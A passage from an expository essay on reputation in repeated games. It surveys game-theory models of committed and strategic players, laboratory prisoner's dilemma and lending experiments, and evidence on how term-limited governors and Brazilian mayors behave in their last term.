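Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, trace this failure to Column never seeing how Row would reward or punish a departure. Their model therefore adds noise, so that players sometimes defect when they mean to cooperate, or cooperate when they mean to defect. Column then sees each of Row's rewards and punishments from time to time and learns what triggers them. If Column is patient and Row is even more patient, Row can secure almost the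 highest payoff that leaves Column no worse off than its minimax payoff.

But noise does not make Row fair. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 1, a lone defector earns 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If accidents happen 1% of the time, Row's payoff comes close to 1.48 in every equilibrium. Row can get this much if Column always cooperates while Row cooperates only every other round, which leaves Column with about 0. Against a short-run opponent, Row's Stackelberg action in this game is to defect, so tit-for-tat is worth imitating only when the opponent cares about the future. With less noise, Row must be more patient for the guarantee to hold, and without noise it can fail.

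When both players are equally patient, knowing which types are possible is not enough to predict the outcome. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, lets two players in a prisoner's dilemma also offer each other binding deals. If the only committed type is a tough one that always defects and refuses any deal worth less than 1, each strategic player ends up with exactly 1, however unlikely that type is. Wolitzky then adds a soft type that looks the same at first but becomes willing to settle over time. If nine in ten committed players are soft, almost any division of the two available points can be an equilibrium, from 0.1 and 1.9 to 1.9 and 0.1. Imitating the tough type no longer helps, because the opponent holds out in the hope of facing a soft one. The prediction therefore depends on how common each type is relative to the others, which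 outsiders are unlikely to know.

### When even the most honest player is tempted

All the committed types so far are immune to temptation, an assumption that Pei (2020) drops in *Trust and Betrayals*. A seller again meets an endless series of short-run customers. The seller earns 1 by betraying a customer who trusts them, 1 − *c* by being honest, and 0 if the customer refuses. Customers know that honesty costs every seller something (*c* > 0), but not how much.

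A seller can still benefit from seeming more honest than it is. If *b* is the trust threshold and *m* is the lowest cost that customers think possible, the most that a very patient seller can earn on average is

(1 − *bc*) × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *bm*).

The first factor is the seller's Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would earn if it could commit to being honest just often enough to keep customers' trust. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the seller's cost is 0.6. If customers knew the cost, the seller could earn at most 0.4. If they think it might be as low as 0.2, the maximum rises to about 0.62, and if they think it might be 0.01, it rises to almost 0.70, the full Stackelberg payoff. Nothing else about customers' beliefs affects the maximum, not even how likely they think the lowest cost is. Only the seller with the lowest cost gains nothing from customers' uncertainty, because there is no lower-cost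 seller for it to imitate.

In these high-payoff equilibria, even the most honest type of seller must sometimes betray customers. If that type never did, a single betrayal would prove that a seller was another type, and the other types could not profit from their reputation for long. Because the most honest type sometimes betrays customers, the others can do so too, then rebuild their reputation and start again. Pei calculates how often this happens for sellers whose cost is neither the highest nor the lowest possible. With *b* at 0.5 and the lowest cost at 0.2, these sellers are honest in 44% of rounds, betray trust in another 44%, and customers refuse them in the remaining 11%.

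These are the best outcomes for the seller, and Pei acknowledges that there are also equilibria in which nobody ever trusts the seller. They also depend on the game having no last round. If the players knew which round was last, backward induction would rule out cooperation as long as every type felt some temptation to betray, however small. Cooperation in a finite trust game therefore depends on the possibility that a player would honour trust even with nothing more to gain.

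### Where principled players come from

That possibility needs an explanation, since the 1982 models assume it. Pei objects that a committed type follows the same rule whatever the stakes, so a theorist cannot predict how its behaviour would change with circumstances. Some of these types also look implausible. The firm in the previous section profited most from a reputation for working hard at random, just over half the time. Pei shows that a player would choose to randomise in every round only if indifferent between all the outcomes. For a seller, this means that effort costs nothing and customers bring no benefit.

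Researchers have proposed several origins for principled behavior. As described earlier, Weinstein and Yildiz derive any rule of conduct from unusual beliefs about payoffs. Pei also cites work by Caruana and Einav in which players become committed because they would lose something by changing course. This may be closer to how a company or a government binds itself, though a large enough prize could outweigh that loss. *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (Guttman, 1996) models strategic players and tit-for-tat players evolving side by side in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model produces the uncertainty that Kreps and colleagues assumed. Guttman predicts more voluntary cooperation in societies where people move house less, which researchers could check.

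In their supplement to the 2016 article, Weinstein and Yildiz show that a researcher who sees only the outcomes of a repeated game could hardly tell players who might be committed from players who are unsure about payoffs.

### When looking principled does harm

If outsiders worry more about meeting a bad player than they hope to meet a principled one, concern for reputation can destroy cooperation that would otherwise have been easy. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with the mechanic game mentioned in the previous section. A car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see which repair the mechanic made but not whether it was needed. Suppose the honest mechanic has the same interests as the motorist, so that for both of them the right repair is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying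 away is worth 0.

If everyone knows that the mechanic is honest, every car gets the right repair. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is a bad type who always replaces the engine. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, explain how the market then collapses, and with these numbers it happens as follows:

1. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After eight in a row the probability is above two thirds, and motorists stay away for good.
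2. After seven in a row, an honest mechanic who finds a car that really needs an engine faces a choice. Replacing it earns 1 and ends the business. A needless tune-up loses 2 but proves that the mechanic isn't the bad type, and so secures 1 in every later round. A mechanic who values the next round at more than 75% of this one chooses the tune-up.
3. Motorists foresee this. After seven engines in a row, they can expect only tune-ups from an honest mechanic and only engines from a bad one, so they lose on average and stay away.
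4. The seventh engine is now the one that ends the business, so the honest mechanic avoids it too. The same reasoning applies to the sixth, and eventually to the first, so no motorist ever comes.

Each step depends on the mechanic being patient, so patience destroys cooperation here, although it protects cooperation in the earlier models. As the mechanic becomes perfectly patient, the mechanic's payoff approaches zero in every Nash equilibrium.

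Two conditions produce this result. Outsiders must be free to stay away, and every action that would attract them must carry some risk of being mistaken for the bad type's conduct. Ely and colleagues suggest that doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund may face the same problem. A leader suspected of being committed to taking control might face it too. Letting motorists find out whether a repair worked does not help unless the information is perfectly accurate. Adding a type committed to honest repairs helps only if that type is likely enough compared with the bad one.

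Limiting what motorists remember does not help much either. The market still collapses if they see a long recent history, and *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* shows that a short history prevents the collapse only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions. Ely and Välimäki find that the market can avoid the loss if motorists also have long-run objectives. A motorist who expects to return has a reason to put up with some suspicious repairs while learning what kind of mechanic they have.

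## Do people in laboratory games behave as the model says?

Economists have tested reputation models by paying people to play repeated games, each a series of rounds with the same partner. The subjects are usually anonymous and know from the start how many rounds there are. In most experiments they play many games, with a new partner for each game, so researchers can see how experience changes their behavior.

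These experiments cannot refute the general theorem of Kreps and colleagues, because the games described below last at most ten rounds, too few for the theorem's ceiling on rounds with defection to guarantee any cooperation at a plausible prior. They can test the model's predicted pattern of play and the exact solutions of simpler games.

The model has two main rivals. People may learn by trial and error when to stop cooperating, or some of them may care about fairness or about their partner's earnings. Any of these could produce cooperation that breaks down near the end, so that pattern alone cannot decide between them. They differ in other predictions:

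| Explanation | A person's first game | With more games | If a partner's selfish past comes to light | The last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation-building | Cooperation until near the end | No change unless beliefs change | Cooperation collapses | Only committed types cooperate |
| Learning | Erratic play | Players settle on a round in which to stop, then move it | Players adjust to how long that partner tends to cooperate | Defection, once learned |
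| Altruism or fairness | Cooperation throughout | Little change | Altruists carry on, but people who return like for like may not | Cooperation continues |

### A lending game with honest borrowers built in

The lending game has an exact solution, so Camerer and Weigelt could compare their subjects' behavior with it. They created the committed types by giving a small share of borrowers payoffs that made repaying the better choice. As the rounds passed, lenders became less willing to lend and the remaining borrowers reneged more often, roughly as sequential equilibrium predicts.

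The frequencies fitted a higher prior than the one the experimenters had set. Lenders behaved as if about 17% of the borrowers who stood to gain by reneging would repay anyway. Camerer and Weigelt called this a "homemade prior", because subjects brought it into the laboratory with them. To test it, they ran further sessions in which every borrower stood to gain by reneging. The model predicts no loans in those sessions if everyone takes the payoffs at face value, but subjects played much as it predicts for a prior of 17%. In the trust game described earlier, with a trust threshold of 50%, a prior of 17% would lead outsiders to trust the player for certain in the first six of eight rounds.

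Other researchers later repeated the experiment with the same payoffs and got similar results. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, subjects responded systematically in the opposite direction from the one the model predicted, which a homemade prior could not explain.

Part of the difficulty may come from an odd feature of the equilibrium. If abusing trust earns *g* times as much as honouring it, an indifferent outsider near the end trusts with probability 1 − 1/*g*. Raising *g* from 2 to 4 raises the chance of trust from 50% to 75% without changing the player's chance of honouring it. Few real lenders would lend more readily to someone with more to gain by reneging. The good fit at one set of payoffs may therefore mean only that people's behaviour resembles the equilibrium at those payoffs.

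### Raising the chance of a principled partner

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the prisoner's dilemma itself. They varied whether subjects could build a reputation by comparing people who kept one partner for ten rounds with people who played single rounds. They also varied subjects' beliefs about their partners by giving some of them a known chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, which comes closest to setting the prior δ directly.

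People who kept the same partner cooperated more, especially in the early rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that subjects' responses strongly supported the model. They also found signs of "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that subjects bring from outside the experiment. Subjects' beliefs about the chance of meeting an altruist may have matched the actual chance. This matters because the model assumes that the prior is correct and that everyone knows it.

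Yet their subjects had to learn to play as the model describes. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from this experiment and four others, with 340 subjects in all. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, only 36% of subjects cooperated in the first round of their first game, and the first defection came in round 1.5 on average. By the last game, 86% cooperated in the first round, and the first defection came in round 5.5 on average. Cooperation in the final round fell from 14% to zero between the first and last games.

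### Learning when to stop

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had already raised this as an objection to the reputation model. They put 35 first-year economics and business students in separate rooms and had each play 25 ten-round games by intercom. Each player earned 60 pfennigs in a round of mutual cooperation and 10 in a round of mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector earned 145 and the partner lost 50, which is a gain of 2.7 and a loss of 1.2 in the units used earlier.

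In the first game, only three of the 18 pairs reached four rounds of mutual cooperation in a row and then either kept cooperating or switched to defection for good. By the thirteenth game, 16 pairs did so, and almost every pair did in the last five games. But subjects began planning to defect earlier. The average planned round of defection fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, counting 11 for subjects who did not plan to defect. Final averages in the six groups ranged from 5.5 to 9.0.

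Selten and Stoecker had to infer about a third of these plans from subjects' written reasons, stated expectations and earlier games, because the partner defected first. Embrey and colleagues note this, and also that Selten and Stoecker used only one set of payoffs.

Selten and Stoecker explained the shift with a simple learning rule. Suppose a player plans to defect in round 9.

- If the partner defects earlier, the player moves the plan to round 8 next time with some probability.
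- If both defect in round 9, the player moves to round 8 with a lower probability.
- If the partner was still cooperating, the player may have stopped too soon, and moves to round 10 with some probability.

Each player has their own three probabilities. Of 585 responses, only 21 went in a direction the rule excludes. Selten and Stoecker estimated the probabilities from the first 20 games and used them to successfully predict the last five. The rule doesn't require players to have beliefs about types or to reason back from the end.

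They objected that Kreps and colleagues' model implies the mature pattern, cooperation until near the end, from the first game, whereas real subjects first learn to cooperate and only then discover that it pays to stop before the end. They also doubted that a love of cooperation could explain the results, because those who defected near the end clearly preferred the money. That argument applies to the defectors, but not to the three subjects who cooperated until their partner defected and explained this policy in writing.

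The objection is strong if the model is meant to describe beginners. The model might still describe how people play once they have experience, since they can hardly know how many principled partners to expect until they have met some. In that case, the prior comes from experience, which the model leaves out.

### Why the experiments seemed to disagree

Selten and Stoecker found that the first defection came earlier as subjects gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found that it came later. Embrey and colleagues show how the same process could produce both results. Experienced subjects tend to use what these researchers call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round, or until the partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game.

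Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, rather than cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on (a threshold strategy). In all the earlier experiments with games of eight or ten rounds, less than half of first-game play fitted a threshold strategy. By the last game, more than three quarters did in every version but one. As people stop defecting haphazardly in the early rounds, the average first defection comes later, even if nobody has become more cooperative. Someone who always means to defect in round 5, but at first carries out the plan correctly only 60% of the time, will appear to grow more patient as they make fewer mistakes. Meanwhile, players choose to defect earlier, because the best reply to a partner who starts defecting in round 5 is to start in round 4. Whether the average first defection comes later or earlier depends on which change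 is faster.

Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with undergraduates at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games each. In the version most favourable to cooperation, the first defection moved later on average over the early games. But among pairs who cooperated in round 1, it came earlier as they gained experience. After round 1, the most common round for a first defection became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

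### What makes people start cooperating

Games lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs were either "easy" or "difficult" for cooperation. To compare the four versions, Embrey and colleagues used a break-even probability. Imagine a player who either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects, and who thinks the partner is following one of these two plans. Using *a* and *b* for the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator, and *H* for the number of rounds, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of a cooperative partner is above

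−*b* / (*H* − *a* − *b*).

This is the same gamble that Column faces in Kreps and colleagues' proof. It leaves out the extra gain from defecting in the last round.

| Version | *a* | *b* | Break-even probability | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 4 | −2.83 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
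| Difficult, 8 rounds | 4 | −2.83 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 2 | −1.42 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 2 | −1.42 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle versions have the same break-even probability, but backward induction takes eight steps in one and four in the other. If people cooperated because they could not reason back that far, they should have cooperated more in the longer game, but first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. A longer game therefore seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making the gamble more valuable. This counts against John Nash's suggestion that people fail to think a long game through, at least as an explanation of why they start cooperating. It fits the reputation model, in which a small prior becomes worth acting on when enough rounds remain.

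Embrey and colleagues also estimated a learning model for each subject and simulated 100,000 sessions of each version of the game. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, though it kept declining slowly. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%. When they gave the simulated players from the easy version the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games. Removing the most cooperative players sped up the unravelling of cooperation only slightly. In these simulations, payoffs mattered far more for sustaining cooperation than the presence of especially principled people.

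Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, got a similar result from simulations in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Cooperation eventually disappeared, but it could flourish for long periods when play seemed to have settled. He attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to the limited set of strategies it allowed.

### Showing players each other's past

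Researchers at Ohio State University tested the reputation model's prediction that cooperation ends once players are exposed as strategic. They had 264 students play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds.

Each student played five games with different partners and then, after an unexpected announcement, five more with new partners. In about half the sessions, both players in the second block could see everything the other had done in the first. In the remaining sessions only the second mover could see the other's record, so the first mover still could not tell what kind of partner to expect. During the first five games, the students did not know that anyone would see their record, so they had no reason to make it look good.

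In the first block, 39% of second movers usually defected the first time a partner trusted them. Another 18% cooperated for a while and then defected for good, as a strategic player does in the model. Either record shows that a player is not committed to tit-for-tat. Each player also knew that the other had seen the records, so nobody could keep up a pretence as players can in Kreps and colleagues' variants.

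Cooperation was slightly higher, rather than collapsing, when second movers' records were visible, although the evidence for an increase is weak (p-values of 0.06 and 0.07 for the two sides). Only 26% of the exposed second movers who had defected in either of these ways mostly defected from the start in the second block. Among previously distrustful first movers, 73% became trusting when they could see their partner's record, compared with 32% when they could not.

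This result is the hardest to reconcile with the reputation model. A defender of the model could reply that a bad record rules out tit-for-tat but not every other useful disposition. A partner who has repeatedly cooperated for six rounds before defecting may well do so again, so it is worth cooperating with them for five. The researchers offered a similar explanation, in which players make simple guesses about how long a partner will cooperate and do not ask whether the partner's plan is rational. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to stop in any round, the best plan is to cooperate until the next-to-last round. However, first movers who had been trusting from the start cooperated for fewer rounds with partners whose records showed defection.

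In another experiment, two-person teams played against each other, and teammates discussed their moves by computer chat. The researchers who read the messages found no sign that teams thought about how their opponents saw them or tried to pass as a principled player. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might be thinking the same. People may therefore cooperate as the model predicts without doing the reasoning described in the model.

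### Players who refuse to defect first

Most of these experiments lasted no longer than an afternoon, which is too short to show whether cooperation would disappear. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had the same people play online on 20 weekdays in August 2015. The 94 who completed the experiment played up to 400 ten-round games each, against randomly chosen anonymous partners.

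For about a week, the first defection came earlier from day to day, and then it stopped shifting. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout. Between 15% and 20% of games contained no defection. That requires two players who will not defect first, and if 40% of people are like that, two of them will meet by chance in 16% of games.

Individual records gave nearly the same share. In at least 80% of their games during the stable period, 36 players (38%) cooperated until their partner defected. They earned less than the others every day from the second onwards. In a survey afterwards, 38 people said they had followed this policy throughout, including 33 of the 36. Some mentioned the other player's earnings, fairness or guilt, while others thought cooperating was in their own interest in such a long experiment. Mao and colleagues could not tell which motive mattered most.

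Other players began with good intentions but gave them up. One wrote, "I was only being cheated over and over again in the final rounds", and described defecting in round 10, then in round 9 and finally in round 8.

A short calculation shows why unravelling might stop there. In this experiment a lone defector earned 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1, in the units used earlier. Suppose 40% of players are resilient cooperators, who never defect first, and everyone else defects from round *m*. A player who defects one round before the others earns *m* points in total. A player who waits until round 10 earns 11 points against a resilient cooperator and *m* − 2 against anyone else. The average is 3.2 + 0.6*m*.

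| Others defect from | Defect one round earlier | Wait until round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | 9 points | 8.6 points |
| Round 8 | 8 points | 8 points |
| Round 7 | 7 points | 7.4 points |

Players gain by defecting before the others do until the others are defecting as early as round 8. After that, it is better to wait and defect against the resilient cooperators at the end. In the stable period of the experiment, players who were not resilient cooperators first defected in round 8.2 on average.

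Mao and colleagues also simulated populations with different shares of resilient cooperators. Cooperation unravelled all the way to the first round when the share was below about 10%, and survived when it was higher. The same kind of calculation gives this threshold. If a share *s* of players are resilient and everyone else defects from the start, always defecting earns 2*s* on average, while cooperating until round 10 earns 11*s* − (1 − *s*), which is more if *s* is above 10%.

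This supports the 1982 model's central claim, provided a large enough minority of players really are principled. But players seem to learn the size of that minority by meeting its members over many games, whereas the model assumes that everyone knows it beforehand.

The result seems to conflict with Embrey and colleagues' simulations, in which cooperation kept declining and the most cooperative players made little difference. One possible reason is that New York University had too few resilient cooperators. By the same calculation, about 17% of players would need to be resilient cooperators in the easy eight-round version, but only 3% of subjects cooperated in its last round in later games. The long experiment was also unusually favourable to cooperation. More than 80% of its players cooperated in the first round on the first day, compared with 40–60% in most earlier work. Its players came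 from two pools of about 50 people, so each met the same partner about eight times. They could not recognise one another, but they could have guessed that cooperating would make the pool more cooperative. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation might not last if players never expected to meet again.

### How many people cooperate in a known last round?

Cooperation in the last round gives the best estimate of how many people are principled. Across the 11 versions of the five experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, 10% to 37% of subjects cooperated in the last round of their first game, with a median of 22%. In the last round of their last game, the range was zero to 27%, with a median of 7%. In the New York experiment, last-round cooperation fell from 8% in the first 15 games to under 4% in the rest.

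Some of the early cooperation was probably confusion, since it faded with practice. But the later figures understate people's willingness to cooperate, because by the last round many partners have already defected and even a principled player may be retaliating. A better measure is the share who would cooperate in the last round with a partner who had always cooperated. Mao and colleagues' 38% comes close to measuring this. In Selten and Stoecker's experiment, three of 35 subjects, or 9%, clearly followed such a policy.

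Another experiment directly separated sincere from strategic cooperation. Its games had an uncertain end, but second movers could make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Between a third and two thirds of those who cooperated did so only if the round was not the last. The rest returned cooperation even in the last round, when they knew they had nothing more to gain.

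A reasonable estimate is therefore that 10% to 40% of people will cooperate in a known last round if their partner has always cooperated. Camerer and Weigelt's homemade prior of 17% falls within this range, although it measures what lenders seemed to expect rather than what borrowers did. The range is wide because the experiments differ in payoffs, subjects and length.

It also comes from small temptations. Players in the long online experiment earned an average of $4.47 for 200 rounds, so defecting against a cooperator in the last round gained them about one cent. In Selten and Stoecker's experiment, the same move gained 85 pfennigs, and fewer subjects appear to have resisted it. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the size of the temptation caused this difference.

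## How do politicians behave in a term they know to be their last?

Laboratory players who cooperated in a known last round usually gave up only small sums. Legal term limits provide a test with real leaders and bigger temptations. A governor or mayor who cannot run again is in a known last round, and voters have seen the earlier ones. If concern for reputation keeps strategic politicians honest, they should behave worse once they cannot be re-elected.

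### A reputation model with two terms

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) adapts a model by Timothy Besley to politicians who can serve two terms. Some politicians are committed types, who are honest and always do what voters want. The others are corrupt, and in each term they can gain a private benefit by choosing a policy that harms voters. The size of the benefit varies at random. Voters see only how well they fared before choosing between the incumbent and an unknown challenger.

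In the second term, every corrupt politician takes the benefit. In the first term, a politician who takes it loses the next election, because voters know an honest one would never have harmed them. A corrupt politician therefore takes it only if it is worth more than another term. Suppose benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 3, holding office is worth another 0.5 per term, and politicians value the next term at 80% of this one. A second term is then worth 0.8 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 1.6, so a corrupt politician turns down any benefit smaller than 1.6, or 53% of them.

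Unlike the lenders in the earlier trust games, who can refuse to lend, voters must give the office to somebody. An incumbent therefore only has to look more honest than a random challenger, and any incumbent who has behaved well meets that standard.

The election also changes who reaches the last term. The table follows 100 new mayors, of whom 20 are honest.

| Share of corrupt mayors who resist in the first term | Mayors who steal in the first term | Mayors who win a second term | Share of second-term mayors who steal |
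|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 28 | 29% |
| 30% | 56 | 44 | 55% |
| 60% | 32 | 68 | 71% |
| 90% | 8 | 92 | 78% |

If few corrupt mayors resist stealing in their first term, the election removes most of them. The mayors who reach a last term are then mostly honest and steal less often than newcomers, even though every corrupt mayor among them behaves worse than before. With these numbers, theft is more common in the last term than in the first only if more than about 31% of corrupt mayors resist at the start. Comparing first and last terms therefore combines two effects that can cancel out, because mayors in their last term have less incentive to behave well but are also more likely to be honest.

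### Governors who cannot stand again

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, used term limits to test a "reputation-building model" of politics. They compared United States governors between 1950 and 1986 who could not run again because of a term limit with those who could. Taxes and spending per person were higher under the governors who could not run again, and the evidence for this came from Democratic governors' terms.

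Higher taxes are not clearly a betrayal, since whether they are good or bad depends partly on a person's ideology, as Fowler (2024) points out in *Term Limits*, a guide to the research. He adds that most term-limited governors have won several elections, so comparing them with governors who can run again mixes the effects of incentives and selection.

When Besley and Case repeated their analysis in 2003 with data up to the mid-1990s, they also found that the effect had gradually disappeared, and they suspected that they had left out an important variable. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, argue that the missing variable was the length of the limit. In the early postwar years, most term-limited governors could serve only one term, so they had never faced re-election. Nearly a third of the states later moved to two-term limits,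 and governors in their last term were then mostly people who had already been re-elected once.

Fourteen states made this change between 1965 and 1992, which let Alt and colleagues separate the two effects. Their baseline was first-term governors who could not run again. First-term governors who could run again had won the same number of elections, so they differed from the baseline mainly in having a reelection incentive. Second-term governors who could not run again lacked that incentive, like the baseline, but they had already won reelection once.

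| Difference from first-term governors who could not run again | First term, could run again (incentive) | Second term, could not run again (selection and experience) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | 5% lower | 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | 4% lower | 3% lower |
| State's borrowing cost | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher, but statistically uncertain |

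The incentive to win re-election reduced taxes and spending by about as much as the better quality of governors who had already won it did. Second-term governors who could not run again therefore taxed and spent almost as little as first-term governors who could. Comparing only these two groups would suggest that a last term changes nothing, which is roughly what Besley and Case found in the later data.

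A state might have changed its law to keep a popular governor, which would distort the comparison. Alt and colleagues therefore left out the governors who were in office when the law changed, and the estimates stayed the same or grew. They also compared states with two-term limits to states with none. State borrowing costs were 0.12 percentage points higher, and taxes about 3% higher, under second-term governors who could not run again than under those who could. The differences in spending and growth were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

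This is good evidence that selection can hide a loss of incentive, but weaker evidence for the reputation models. Alt and colleagues assume that governors differ in how competent they are, not how principled, and in their model every governor makes less effort in a last term. They also cannot separate selection from experience, since only re-elected governors gain a second term's experience. Their second-term governors may have been better at the job without being any more honest.

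Term limits might also help voters select better politicians. In *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, Smart and Sturm argue that a limit makes office less valuable, so incumbents have less reason to hide their real preferences and voters can more easily remove those whose preferences differ from their own. This corresponds to moving up a row in the table of 100 mayors, where more mayors steal in the first term and fewer of those who reach the second are corrupt. They show that a two-term limit can leave voters better off overall.

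### Audited mayors in Brazil

Ferraz and Finan's evidence is closer to the reputation models because it measures theft. From 2000, Brazilian mayors could run for a second consecutive term. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money since 2001. About 10 to 15 auditors spent roughly a week in each one. In Itapetinga, they found that 12 of the town's 16 calls for bids to supply school lunches had drawn only one bid. The town had posted each call an hour before its deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had answered in time.

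Ferraz and Finan used audit reports on 496 municipalities to add up the money involved in rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated invoices. This came to 7.4% of the audited money under second-term mayors, and was 1.9 percentage points (about 27%) lower under first-term mayors. After they adjusted for differences between the mayors and between the municipalities, the gap was 2.7 points.

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments*, a 2007 draft by Ferraz and Finan, reported that 57% more money was misappropriated under mayors in their final term, a figure that sounds much larger. Much of the difference between the figures comes from the choice of baseline. A gap of 2.7 points is 36% of 7.4%, but 57% of the 4.7% left after subtracting the gap.

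Several checks suggest that the loss of incentive caused the gap:

- **Differences between places.** Some towns may both tolerate corruption and re-elect their mayors. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared places where the incumbent had narrowly won in 2000 with places where the incumbent had narrowly lost. The gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, although these estimates are less precise.
- **Selection.** Second-term mayors had won re-election, so Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win it in 2004. The gap grew to 4.0 points. Part of that growth may have come from the audits, which hurt corrupt mayors' chances. When Ferraz and Finan used first-term mayors whom they predicted would have won without an audit, it was 3.4 points.
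- **Experience.** Mayors might learn to steal over time. But second-term mayors were also 3.8 points more corrupt than first-term mayors who had held the office in an earlier period.
- **Violations that voters don't notice.** First-term and second-term mayors committed about as many administrative violations that voters could not easily see, such as awarding a contract with too few bidders when the town still got what it paid for. Experience should have increased these too.

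First-term mayors also worked harder for voters as the election approached. They were about 6 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to win a federal grant for public works in their first year, but 14 points more likely in the election year.

In places with no local radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors were almost 10 points more corrupt than first-term mayors, compared with only 1.4 points in places that had one. Second-term mayors were 5.3 points less corrupt in places with local media than in places without, while first-term mayors were 3.3 points more corrupt. Ferraz and Finan's model can explain this. If journalists are likely to expose a corrupt mayor anyway, restraint in the first term gains the mayor little. More of the corrupt mayors then steal in their first term and lose office, so those who reach a second term are less corrupt.

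Separate evidence shows that voters use information about incumbents' corruption. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) compared municipalities that the government audited before an election with those it audited afterwards. Audits before the election cut incumbents' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station.

### Legislators who slacken

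Following the same politician across terms is the clearest way to remove selection effects. Fowler describes a 2022 article in which Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall compared state legislators' behavior in terms when they could and could not run again. In their last terms, legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less in committee and missed more votes.

Results for members of the United States Congress are less clear. Alt and colleagues cite two studies in which retiring members voted less often, with no detectable change in how they voted. Three others found that members voted more in line with their own views in a final term. Both kinds of behavior are milder defections than the theft by Brazilian mayors.

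### Is this the defection that the model predicts?

In the reputation models, a strategic player always abuses trust in the last round. The measured effects of a last term are much smaller. Taxes and spending differ by 3% to 5% in the American states, and the share of audited money linked to corruption differs by about two to three percentage points in Brazil. Even under second-term mayors, that share was below 8%.

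These averages are compatible with the model, because they combine committed and strategic politicians and do not show how many changed their conduct. A gap of 1.9 points could mean that 19% of mayors went from stealing nothing to stealing 10% of the money, or that every mayor stole 1.9 points more. The reputation model predicts something like the first case, while the second would suggest that most people are a little less careful when nobody will judge them. Ferraz and Finan also report that second-term mayors committed about 2.1 corrupt acts each, compared with 1.7 for first-term mayors, which fits either explanation.

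The model also gives a reason to expect only a modest change between terms. In the trust game described earlier, with a prior of 10% and a trust threshold of 50%, the end phase lasts four rounds. If each term is a round, a two-term career is too short to include the earlier phase in which all strategic players cooperate, so some strategic politicians should misbehave from the start. Consistent with this, first-term mayors stole about three quarters as much as second-term mayors. Evidence from two-term limits can therefore show what happens when reelection incentives disappear, but not whether strategic players would behave well for a long time beforehand.

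The audits also do not give a reliable count of principled politicians. Auditors found no corrupt acts in 21% of municipalities, which is within the 10% to 40% range from laboratory experiments, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. Some of the clean mayors were in a first term and may have been behaving well for strategic reasons, auditors may have missed some thefts, and an honest mayor can have dishonest officials.

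### What still restrains a politician in a last term

Politicians in their last term can still be prosecuted. In Brazilian municipalities with a resident judge, where prosecution is more likely, Ferraz and Finan found only a small difference in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors. Low theft in last terms may therefore be due as much to fear of prosecution, which the reputation models leave out, as to principle.

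Parties outlast their politicians and have their own reputations, so they have a reason to discipline a member who is about to leave. They don't always succeed. Policy changed most clearly under Democratic governors who could not run again, and the Democratic party appears to have suffered at the polls after their terms.

Some politicians who must leave office after their current term can still run again later. A Brazilian mayor can run again after sitting out one term, and 12% of those in a second term from 2001 to 2004 won the office back in 2008. Another 9% ran for higher office. Ferraz and Finan conclude that if these prospects restrained second-term mayors, the true effect of losing all future elections is larger than their estimate.

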